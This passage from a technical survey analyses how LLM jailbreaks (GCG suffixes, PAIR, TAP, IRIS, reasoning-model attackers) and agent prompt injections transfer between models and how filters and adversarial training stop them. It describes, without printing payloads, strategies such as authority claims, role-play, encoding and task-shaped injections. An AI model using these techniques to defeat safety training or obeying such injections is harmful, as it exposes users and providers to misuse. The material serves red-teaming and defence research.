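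The first four columns describe transfer between requests to the same model (universality). Only the last column describes transfer between models, from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, and it is based on 9,900 combinations. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that no effect was significant. Suffixes therefore transferred much more readily from Llama 3.2, the better-defended model, to Qwen than the reverse. A symmetric measure of similarity can't explain this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions.

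Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities affects success. They had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways and found that versions more aligned with refusal were slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlation was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so alignment explained at most about 3% of the variation. They then changed GCG's loss to reward a stronger push on Llama 3.2. Success across 40,000 combinations rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but fell to 0.93% when the push was weighted too heavily. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised success from 29 to 53 cases out of 2,000. These results are consistent with a causal role for both quantities, but the gains are small, and the loss experiments didn't test transfer to another model.

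### Why changes to the input can transfer

Gupta and colleagues explain transfer by whether an attack changes a model's input (the text or image it receives) or directly changes its representation (its activations). They show in a simple mathematical case that input attacks can transfer perfectly, while representation attacks usually fail to transfer.

Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and then multiplies them by fixed weights $w$ to get its output. A second network uses different internal numbers, related to the first by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

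$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to $x$ affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same $d$ to both networks' activations, the first output changes by $w \cdot d$ and the second by $w \cdot Qd$. With $w = d = (1, 0)$ and $Q$ a 90-degree rotation, the first output rises by 1 and the second does not change.

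If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of its effect on the first. This is 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models of about 7 billion parameters.

Experiments with language models fit this prediction. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are embeddings that need not match any real token, on eight independently developed models. The soft prompts hardly ever worked on another model, even one whose embeddings had the same length. They transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only by up to 800 steps of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity of the activations was above 0.9 between those versions and below 0.05 between independent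 models. The soft prompts' results were unstable from run to run, which makes the failures less conclusive.

This theory explains why GCG suffixes can transfer at all, since they consist of real tokens and so change only the input. It doesn't explain why they transfer badly to GPT-4, or why PAIR's prompts do better, because PAIR also changes only the input. The proof assumes two networks that agree on every input. GPT-4 and Vicuna may respond similarly to ordinary sentences, which are common in both models' training data, but very differently to a string of code fragments that appears in neither's.

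### Aiming at refusal

If suffixes transfer by disrupting refusal, optimising them directly for that effect should improve transfer. Huang and colleagues tested this with IRIS, which adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the last token's activations point along the source model's refusal direction. IRIS also replaces the standard affirmative target with the answer the source model gives when the researchers suppress that direction. The finished attack is still text, so under Gupta and colleagues' distinction it acts on the input, even though the search used activations.

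IRIS can guide either GCG or AutoDAN. AutoDAN varies a readable, human-written jailbreak prompt. The table gives success rates on 50 new AdvBench requests, with Llama 3 as the source model and Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
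| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The 76% figure on GPT-4o shows that an attack developed on a small open model can transfer to a much more capable proprietary one, but it comes from the version built on a human-written prompt. On GPT-4o, IRIS added 20 percentage points to both GCG and AutoDAN, while starting from readable text added 54 points with or without IRIS. On GPT-4, each change added more when combined with the other. IRIS added 30 points to GCG and 38 to AutoDAN, and starting from readable text added 14 points without IRIS and 22 with it. Aiming at refusal, as IRIS does, therefore makes a large difference to token-level suffixes, but on GPT-4o starting from readable text made a larger one.

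IRIS also did well against OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The AutoDAN version succeeded on 54% of requests to o1-mini and 66% of requests to o3-mini. These rates, like those in the table, come from sending one prompt per request. When Huang and colleagues tried all 50 prompts on each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, the rate on o1-mini rose to 88%.

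The single prompt, however, was the best of 50 on a separate set of requests. Huang and colleagues define the best prompt for each pair of source and target, so the choice may have relied on replies from the target. Trying 50 prompts on 50 requests takes 2,500 queries, many more than PAIR sends for one request, although the attacker can then reuse the best prompt. On o1-mini, only 538 of 2,500 combinations (about 22%) succeeded, so a typical prompt did much worse than the chosen one. OpenAI's filter blocked another 1,023 before they reached the model.

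One set of results avoids this problem because each prompt was used only on the request it was generated for. In these results, AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o and 14% to GPT-4, compared with 2% and 0% for plain AutoDAN. IRIS therefore improves transfer even without selection. The chosen prompt was also tested on HarmBench, whose requests were not used to develop or choose the prompts. It succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 43% to o1-mini, as scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

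### What can be inferred about proprietary models?

The success of IRIS fits the theory that models share a refusal mechanism, but it also fits Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger attacks on the source model transfer better. Plain GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 3 itself, which left little to transfer, while IRIS succeeded on 58%. A better test would compare suffixes that work equally well on the source model but differ in how far they push its activations away from refusal.

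*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) has the same difficulty. In three open models, a simple classifier could predict from the early and middle layers whether the model would refuse. Guiding AutoDAN with such classifiers on intermediate layers produced the prompts that transferred best, but these attacks were also stronger on the source model.

The evidence for GPT, Claude and Gemini models comes only from their replies. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how similar GPT-4o's activations are to Llama 3's, or check whether an IRIS prompt moves GPT-4o's activations away from a refusal direction. An IRIS prompt that works on GPT-4o may disrupt a similar mechanism there, or GPT-4o may be responding to the meaning of AutoDAN's readable prompt. The GCG version of IRIS is better evidence for a shared mechanism because its suffixes have no obvious meaning, and it succeeded on 11 of 50 requests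 to GPT-4o, compared with one for plain GCG.

How alike two models appear may also depend on the text used to compare them. Akar's German suffix, optimised on Gemma-2-2B, worked on only 5% of prompts to Gemma-2-9B. In another run, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, which then continued from the rewritten version. The resulting suffix worked on all 30 test prompts to Gemma-2-9B, even though the two Gemma models were unchanged, and it did so whether GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting. A plain request can get a model to answer in German more easily than it can overcome a refusal, so the gain may be much smaller for jailbreaks.

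## Why do prompts written by a language model work on many models, and when do they stop working?

Prompts from PAIR and TAP can work on many models because nearly all chat models follow instructions in ordinary language, and because safety training misses some of the situations those prompts describe. The attacks tend to fail when safety training covers the strategy a prompt uses, when the target is much more capable than the attacker model, or when the attacker model refuses to write the prompts. There is less evidence that the attacker model learns from the target's refusals than PAIR's design suggests.

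### Similar training text

Chao and colleagues believe that PAIR's prompts transfer because their meaning exploits weaknesses common to models trained on similar data. They did not test this, and their results only partly support it. Of the prompts that PAIR found on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% worked on Llama 2. Since Vicuna and Llama 2 were pre-trained on the same text, the difference probably comes from Llama 2's stronger safety training, although the Vicuna model was also larger. Similar pre-training text may explain why models interpret a prompt in the same way, but it doesn't determine whether they refuse it.

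In a related explanation, Xu and colleagues attribute transfer to "shared generative priors", meaning that language models tend to cooperate and to continue text in the way it began. They developed prompts on four models and tried them on three smaller or mid-sized open ones. Prompts based on persuasion worked 36% of the time on average, prompts that disguised the request as a different task 32%, PAIR's prompts 28%, and prompts written in a cipher only 4%. The best result, 43%, came from a method that adds optimised tokens to a human-written template, so readable text is not the only kind that transfers. These results fit the explanation but don't test it. A test would require models that had the same safety training but learned from different text.

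PAIR's prompts did better on the new models than on the ones they were written for, by a factor of 1.34 on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is better defended than the target. PAIR seldom succeeds on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of the sources, so even modest success elsewhere produces a high ratio. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a weak target as much as a widely shared vulnerability.

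Human-written attacks can also fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite a public 2026 prompt-injection competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training can fail. The first, "competing objectives", arises because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by giving an innocent-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training. A model may then understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

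To test these ideas, they attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from spring 2023, with 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an agreeing phrase worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, and the opposite rules worked on none. The first comparison rests on only seven successes against two, so the test of the rules, with eight against none, is more convincing. Both results suggest that what the instruction asks for matters, not just the presence of extra text.

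Requests encoded in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, show the effect of mismatched generalization. They succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but 3% of the time on GPT-3.5, which usually could not make sense of them. GPT-4 was capable enough to read Base64, but its safety training did not extend to it. Differences in ability may also explain why ciphers transferred so badly in Xu and colleagues' tests, since an encoded request can only work on a model that can decode it.

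PAIR's three approaches (role-play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority) mostly rely on competing objectives. But GCG exploits both gaps. Its affirmative target uses a model's tendency to continue what it has begun, and its strings look nothing like the requests in ordinary safety training. The two gaps therefore explain why jailbreaks exist better than they explain why PAIR's prompts transfer more often than GCG's suffixes. One plausible difference is that every developer trains its chat model to follow written instructions, but not to respond in a particular way to a meaningless string. A role-play prompt thus creates a similar conflict in each model that understands it, while a suffix may work only on the model it was optimised on.

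In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' weights or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as poorly understood.

Training a model against one attack strategy can stop that strategy while others still work. Wei and colleagues' most successful role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it came inside one of these prompts. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on Claude. Training against role-play may help explain why PAIR almost never succeeded on Claude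 Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1, since role-play had produced nearly all of PAIR's successes on Vicuna. Nobody has tested that link directly, and the two studies used different versions of Claude.

### Does the attacker model learn from refusals?

An attacker model can use the information in a refusal to revise its prompt. For example, if a model trained never to write poems about rain replies that it cannot write about the weather, the attacker model could move the scene indoors or ask for a story instead. A GCG suffix that fails on an API-only model stays the same, because the search ended before the attacker sent it.

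The target's replies can help PAIR and TAP keep the prompts that did well and discard the rest (selection), or help the attacker model write better prompts (learning). There is good evidence for selection. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changed only the judge that scored the target's replies. More capable judges gave higher success rates when only the judge's top-ranked prompt counted, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when a success from any of 25 prompts counted. Better scoring had helped PAIR pick its best prompts but had not helped the attacker model write better ones.

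That experiment does not rule out learning, because the attacker model still received the target's full replies whichever judge was used. The two attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, were also fairly weak, and a stronger model might make more use of a precise score.

Xu and colleagues are more sceptical that the attacker model learns. They describe PAIR as revising its prompts without clear direction, for instance without working out where the target is weak. When they had PAIR write ten prompts for each of 12 questions, the ten prompts had mixed results on nine of the questions. But PAIR samples its wording at random, so some variation would appear even if the attacker model were learning.

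The best strategy for an attack depends on the target model. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ranked eight families of strategy on each of six models. Obfuscating the request ranked first on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Disguising it as work in a professional or technical field ranked first on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-235B but sixth on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rankings are less reliable than ones from a test that gave every family equal attempts, because the search that produced them tried promising strategies more often. Still, differences this large suggest that an attacker who can learn what works on a particular model has an advantage over one who must guess.

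The benefit of learning from refusals remains plausible but unmeasured, since none of these studies ran the equal-query comparison that would isolate it.

### Stronger attacker models

The attacker model strongly affects the success rate. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as TAP's attacker raised the success rate of single-task injections by a factor of 1.2 against Qwen3-4B and 1.6 against GPT-5. For universal injections, the rate rose by a factor of about 4 against Qwen3-4B (from 10.7% to 45.2%) and 12 against GPT-5 (from 0.4% to 4.7%). They conclude that writing a prompt that works for many tasks requires a more capable attacker model, and that the weaker model converged on wording that suited only a few of the tasks.

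Panfilov and colleagues studied attacker strength on a much larger scale, with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from all 22 attacker models so that refusals by the attacker would not affect the comparison. They then ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 HarmBench requests, counting a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. A classifier that had played no part in the search judged the replies. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, to measure each model's general ability.

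An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the median relationship across targets was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If an attacker scores 80% and its target 60%, then $\delta$ is 0.98 and the predicted success rate is 71%. When both score 60%, the prediction falls to 31%, and if the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, it is 8%. The same attacker model can therefore do well against an older target and badly against a newer one.

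The formula uses a target's general ability as a rough proxy for its defences. Three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict, so Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. They suspect that Meta's choices in safety training were responsible. Newer models tend to be more capable and better trained to refuse, so the study can't separate the effects of capability and safety training on resistance. In the competition that Hofer and colleagues cite, capability and resistance were only weakly linked across model families.

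An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in psychology, philosophy and similar subjects than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, because models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others.

### Reasoning models as attackers

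Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four reasoning models as attackers. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models for every one of 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target received the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless small talk and approach the request gradually. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

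The paper's overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Results for single models varied much more.

| Model | Role | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker, against any of the nine targets | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker, against any of the nine targets | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker, against any of the nine targets | 71% |
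| Qwen3-235B | Attacker, against any of the nine targets | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target of all four attackers | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target of all four attackers | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target of all four attackers | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target of all four attackers | 3% |

When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than about 4% of them. But each target had only one chance to answer the direct request and 40 across the four conversations, so part of the increase may come from repetition. The study also included no attackers without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused the increase.

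Qwen3-235B failed because it did not keep to the attacker's role, not because it lacked knowledge. It often revealed its planned tactics to the target, although its instructions forbade this, and the target then refused. At other times it confused the two roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A large reasoning model can therefore be a poor attacker.

The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in 85% of their messages, an educational or research setting in 69%, and a hypothetical situation in 66%. Hagendorff and colleagues found little creativity beyond the strategies listed in the attackers' instructions. These percentages don't measure how often each approach worked.

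### When the attacker model refuses

Safety training can also make a model refuse to write attacks. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna. Mixtral found jailbreaks for 88% of requests, Vicuna for 78%, and GPT-3.5 for 69%, although they list GPT-3.5 as more than ten times the size of Vicuna. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because it had more safety training than the other two, and because open models make it easier to enforce the fixed output format that PAIR's software needs. Chance could also account for the nine-point difference between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. Panfilov and colleagues' results fit the safety-training explanation, since more capable models were consistently better attackers once their safety training was removed.

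Hofer and colleagues saw GPT-5-mini refuse in three ways. Sometimes it broke the required format, which stalled the search, and sometimes it kept to the format but wrote a refusal in place of the attack. Most unusually, it sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the instructions that followed, much as Qwen3-235B revealed its own tactics.

At first, about 47% of searches with GPT-5-mini ended in an empty injection or an explicit refusal. After Hofer and colleagues changed the attacker's instructions and the scoring, this fell to about 23%. Empty injections fell from 37% to 2%, but explicit refusals rose from 10% to 21%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so some of its advantage as an attacker may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

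### Strategies that fail on newer models

Hofer and colleagues sorted TAP's successful injections into two broad types. One type, coercive injections, tries to override the user's task, for example by claiming to come from a system administrator or by pretending that the earlier conversation has ended. On Qwen3-4B, a general claim of authority often succeeded at the first attempt, before TAP had refined it. On GPT-5, such claims mostly failed, and the agent carried on with the user's task.

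The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task. Some resembled the document the agent expected to read and included the unwanted action as a routine detail. Others presented the action as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. GPT-5 had apparently become better at ignoring orders from an untrusted source, but it still sometimes followed injected instructions that looked like part of the task.

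GPT-5 also tended to ask for more details before acting, even when the injection included an instruction not to. Asking usually stops an indirect injection, because the attacker isn't there to answer, but it would offer less protection against a jailbreak, where the attacker can reply.

The success of chat jailbreaks also depends on the type of strategy. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests to GPT-3.5, but only 14% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.5% to o1-mini. A method that hides the request inside an apparently harmless task reached 79.5% and 68.5% on these two newer models, but failed every time on Qwen2.5-Max, where PAIR reached 47.5%. A low score for PAIR therefore does not mean that a model resists meaningful prompts in general.

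PAIR's success rate can also vary widely on a single model. Xu and colleagues report 80% on Qwen3-235B, while Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh report 2.7%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh kept the original settings for PAIR and TAP rather than adapting them to newer targets. In their tests, PAIR did not exceed 9% on any of the seven models, and TAP reached 17% on GPT-4o mini and 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because their judge was stricter than human annotators. It labelled 32.5% of a set of replies as jailbreaks, compared with 45.8% by the majority vote of three annotators.

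### Do the prompts work on new tasks?

A prompt that transfers to new tasks on one model can fail to do so on another. Hofer and colleagues held back the travel tasks for testing. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's universal injections worked almost as well on these as on the tasks used for the search, while GCG's lost more of their effect. TAP's injections probably carried over because a claim of authority is as plausible when an agent is booking a flight as when it is managing a bank account.

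On GPT-5, TAP's injections did at least as well on new combinations of tasks within the three original domains, but their success rate in the travel domain was 0%. TAP's average success rate in the travel domain across the two models was about 21%, with all successes coming from Qwen3-4B. The injections that worked on GPT-5 had to fit their context, so wording suited to an office or a bank may have seemed out of place in a travel booking.

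The 0% is less conclusive than it would normally be after 480 trials (24 for each of the 20 travel task pairs), because all of them used injections from just four optimisation runs. Travel was also a difficult domain. Even on Qwen3-4B, an unoptimised planted instruction almost never worked there, compared with about 25% of the time in workplace messaging. A search that included travel tasks might have found injections that worked on GPT-5, but Hofer and colleagues did not run one for the universal attack.

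## What do filters and safety training do to each kind of attack?

Most published defences stop GCG's suffixes far more often than PAIR's prompts. A filter can detect a suffix because its text is so improbable, and changing a few of its characters usually stops it from working. Training against GCG can leave a model that refuses nearly every suffix but still answers most of TAP's prompts. Such defences could have produced the gap on API-only models, but this is uncertain because providers disclose little about their training, and suffixes also transfer poorly to models that nobody trained against GCG.

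### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model and blocks it if the text is too improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

The formula takes an average, so a text doesn't score higher just for being long. A perplexity of 5 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options. The example below treats each word as one token and uses invented probabilities.

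| Text | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rain fell all night | 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.0005 | 4.6 |
| night the all fell rain | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.000000000001 | 251 |

A filter with a threshold of 50 would accept the sentence and block the scrambled version, although both contain the same words. In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in JailbreakBench, so the filter accepts all 100 of those requests. Accepting them doesn't show how often the filter would block legitimate but unusual text, such as computer code or a badly misspelt question.

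### Answering from damaged copies

SmoothLLM relies on an attack being fragile rather than strange. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends them all to the model. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority label. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters.

GCG chooses its tokens for their exact effect on the model. In a suffix of 100 characters, SmoothLLM changes about ten, and each change can replace a token with several unrelated ones. An ordinary sentence can keep its meaning with the same share of its characters changed. A chat model will still correctly interpret "Plezse write a poqm aboot rain", in which three of the 30 characters are wrong.

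The vote increases the difference. Suppose each damaged copy of a suffix has a 20% chance of working, each damaged copy of a readable prompt has a 70% chance, and the copies are independent. The chance that at least six of the ten copies work is then 0.6% for the suffix and 85% for the readable prompt.

### The two attacks against the same defences

Chao and colleagues developed each attack on an undefended model, then sent the finished prompt to the defended one. The GCG suffixes used against the GPT models were optimised on Vicuna, while PAIR developed its prompts by querying each target directly.

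| Target | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG, transferred | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | GCG, transferred | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter stopped nearly all of GCG's attacks but only about one in 12 of PAIR's. Chao and colleagues repeated the test for JailbreakBench with a different judge and got almost the same result. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%.

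SmoothLLM's effect on PAIR is less certain. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna by more than half in the PAIR paper but by only a fifth in JailbreakBench, from 69% to 55%. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and either could explain the difference. GCG's success rate fell to 4% or 5% in both tests.

Oddly, a filter that hardly affected PAIR on Vicuna cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 51% to 17%, and in JailbreakBench from 71% to 17%. PAIR may have needed stranger wording to overcome GPT-3.5's refusals. Some of the drop may also have nothing to do with the filter, because PAIR stops at its first success and a proprietary model can answer differently when the same prompt is sent again. Resending the prompts without a filter would show how many stop working for this reason.

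A perplexity filter can miss an improbable suffix in a long prompt because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose a plain request has 15 tokens with a perplexity of 20, and its suffix has 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 470. If the same suffix follows 400 tokens of ordinary prose, the perplexity is only about 26, and a filter that checks only the whole prompt would probably accept it. This may explain why the filter did so little against the random-search attack in JailbreakBench, which adds optimised tokens to a long human-written template. The attack's success rate fell from 89% to 88% on Vicuna and from 78% to 70% on GPT-4. The filter detects prompts that consist mostly of improbable text, as standard GCG prompts do, but it can miss other token-level attacks.

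In JailbreakBench, the Erase-and-Check defence stopped PAIR more completely than GCG. It deletes tokens from the prompt, up to 20 in this test, and runs a safety classifier on the shortened versions. If the classifier flags any of them, the defence blocks the prompt. On Vicuna, it cut PAIR's success rate from 69% to 0% and GCG's from 80% to 17%. The classifier responds to meaning, so PAIR's fluency gives it no advantage, and the repeated checks provide many chances to catch a disguised request. The checks slow down every reply, but they did not noticeably increase refusals of harmless requests.

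An attacker who knows about a defence can often adapt to it, so static tests like these give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Classifiers that read for meaning

TAP's developers used Llama Guard, the open classifier that served as PAIR's judge, as a filter between the attacker and each target model. If Llama Guard rated the prompt and reply as safe, the attacker received the reply. Otherwise, it received a fixed refusal. The developers ran PAIR and TAP with the filter in place, so both searches could adjust to it.

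The filter changed TAP's success rate little on GPT-4 (90% to 84%), GPT-4o (94% to 96%) and Gemini Pro (96% to 90%), but cut it from 60% to 44% on Claude 3 Opus. PAIR's rate fell further on several models, including from 60% to 39% on GPT-4 and from 86% to 48% on PaLM 2, but doubled from 24% to 48% on Claude 3 Opus. A filter can't make a model easier to attack, so results on these 50 requests must vary considerably between runs.

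TAP may have done better because it can abandon a line of attack that the filter keeps blocking and try another. With the filter, its average on GPT-4o rose from 16 to 50 queries per request. A provider that monitors its API could benefit more from this extra traffic than from the drop of a few points in TAP's success.

That experiment did not include GCG. Xu and colleagues provide the nearest comparison, having tested five defences on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. To represent token-level attacks, they used the same kind of random search with a human-written template. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defence removed.

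| Defence | Template with optimised tokens (Mistral, Llama 3) | PAIR (Mistral, Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, screening prompts | 99%, 100% | 25%, 0% |
| SelfReminder, a safety reminder in the system prompt | 16%, 96% | 15%, 78% |
| Aligner, a second model that rewrites replies | 98%, 99% | 12%, 15% |
| CircuitBreaker, extra safety fine-tuning | 90%, 90% | 47%, 76% |
| Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads the model's activations | 100%, 100% | 96%, 97% |

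Every defence removed at least as large a share of the template attack's successes as of PAIR's. The optimised tokens may not explain this, because Llama Guard also removed 96% to 98% of the successes of GPTFuzzer, which varies human-written templates and uses no optimised tokens. Llama Guard may have recognised the templates or the harmful request inside them. PAIR rewrites the request itself, which leaves less for a classifier to recognise.

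Hidden State Guard was the only defence that removed nearly all of PAIR's successes on both Mistral and Llama 3. It needs the model's internal activations, which a provider can access but an outside attacker cannot. Disguising a request in ordinary language may therefore hide it from a filter that reads only the prompt, while leaving clear traces in the activations. The guard was much weaker against some other attacks. When an attack spread a request over several messages, the guard removed 32% of successes on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3.

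### Training against GCG

Filters work outside the model, but developers can also train the model itself on attacks, a method known as adversarial training. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too long to repeat for every training example.

Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improving them as training proceeds. Each training step works as follows:

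1. The software picks eight attacks from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on each, against the current version of the model.
2. It updates the model so that these attacks become less likely to produce their affirmative targets and more likely to produce a refusal.
3. In the same update, it trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

After every 50 updates, the software restarts a fifth of the attacks, which keeps the pool varied. The second step uses two losses. If $x$ is the attack, $t$ its affirmative target and $r$ a fixed refusal, they are

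$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid x)$$

The first loss is 2.3 when the model gives the target phrase a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The training therefore pushes down the same probability that GCG tries to raise.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2 for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without R2D2. The table covers all 400 text requests in HarmBench.

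| Attack | Zephyr | Model trained with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG, direct | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, transferred | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, direct | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, transferred | 69.3% | 54.3% |

Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with about two thirds of the plain requests. The attacks had little refusal to overcome, so the first column is weak evidence of their strength. R2D2 trained the model to refuse. On HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests, it cut compliance with plain requests from 83% to 1% and GCG's success rate from 90.5% to zero, but TAP still succeeded on 76.5%.

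This is the clearest demonstration that training can make one kind of attack less successful than the other. GCG nearly always failed even with full access to the trained model's weights, so lack of access cannot explain its failure. TAP's transferred prompts worked on 54.3% of requests, though TAP had never queried the trained model while searching for them, whereas GCG's transferred suffixes never worked.

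Readable text was not enough to defeat R2D2, since AutoDAN's prompts and the human-written templates both did badly. So did prompts that a language model wrote but did not refine, whose success rate fell from 60.0% to 7.2%. GCG and the templates keep the request in its original words, whereas PAIR and TAP can rewrite it until the model answers. R2D2 may have taught the model to refuse requests it recognises, with or without a suffix. Mazeika and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that the training helps least against attacks unlike the one it used, and they suggest training on several kinds of attack.

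The training had a modest drawback. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

### Did providers patch GCG?

Zou and colleagues informed providers about GCG before publishing it in July 2023, so providers could have changed their models or filters in response. Blocking the published suffixes would not explain the gap, since HarmBench and JailbreakBench used new ones.

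A perplexity filter on the API would also block new suffixes. But as far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, OpenAI's API had no filters in early 2024. Some of IRIS's GCG suffixes later worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a strict perplexity filter should have stopped most of them. Anthropic and Google have not said publicly what the filters in the Claude and Gemini APIs responded to.

Training on GCG's suffixes is harder to rule out. If OpenAI had added it after July 2023, the November version of GPT-4 should have resisted GCG better than the June version. But HarmBench found that, on the self-contained requests, transferred GCG succeeded 14% of the time on the June version and 21% on the November version, even though compliance with plain requests fell from 10% to 7%. The June version could already have included some training against GCG, but OpenAI would have had little time to add it.

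GPT-3.5 provides another reason for doubt. Transferred GCG suffixes mostly failed on the June 2023 version, but PAL's token search, which could query the model, succeeded on most requests. A model trained with a method like R2D2 should have resisted both. No comparable test exists for GPT-4, where the gap is larger.

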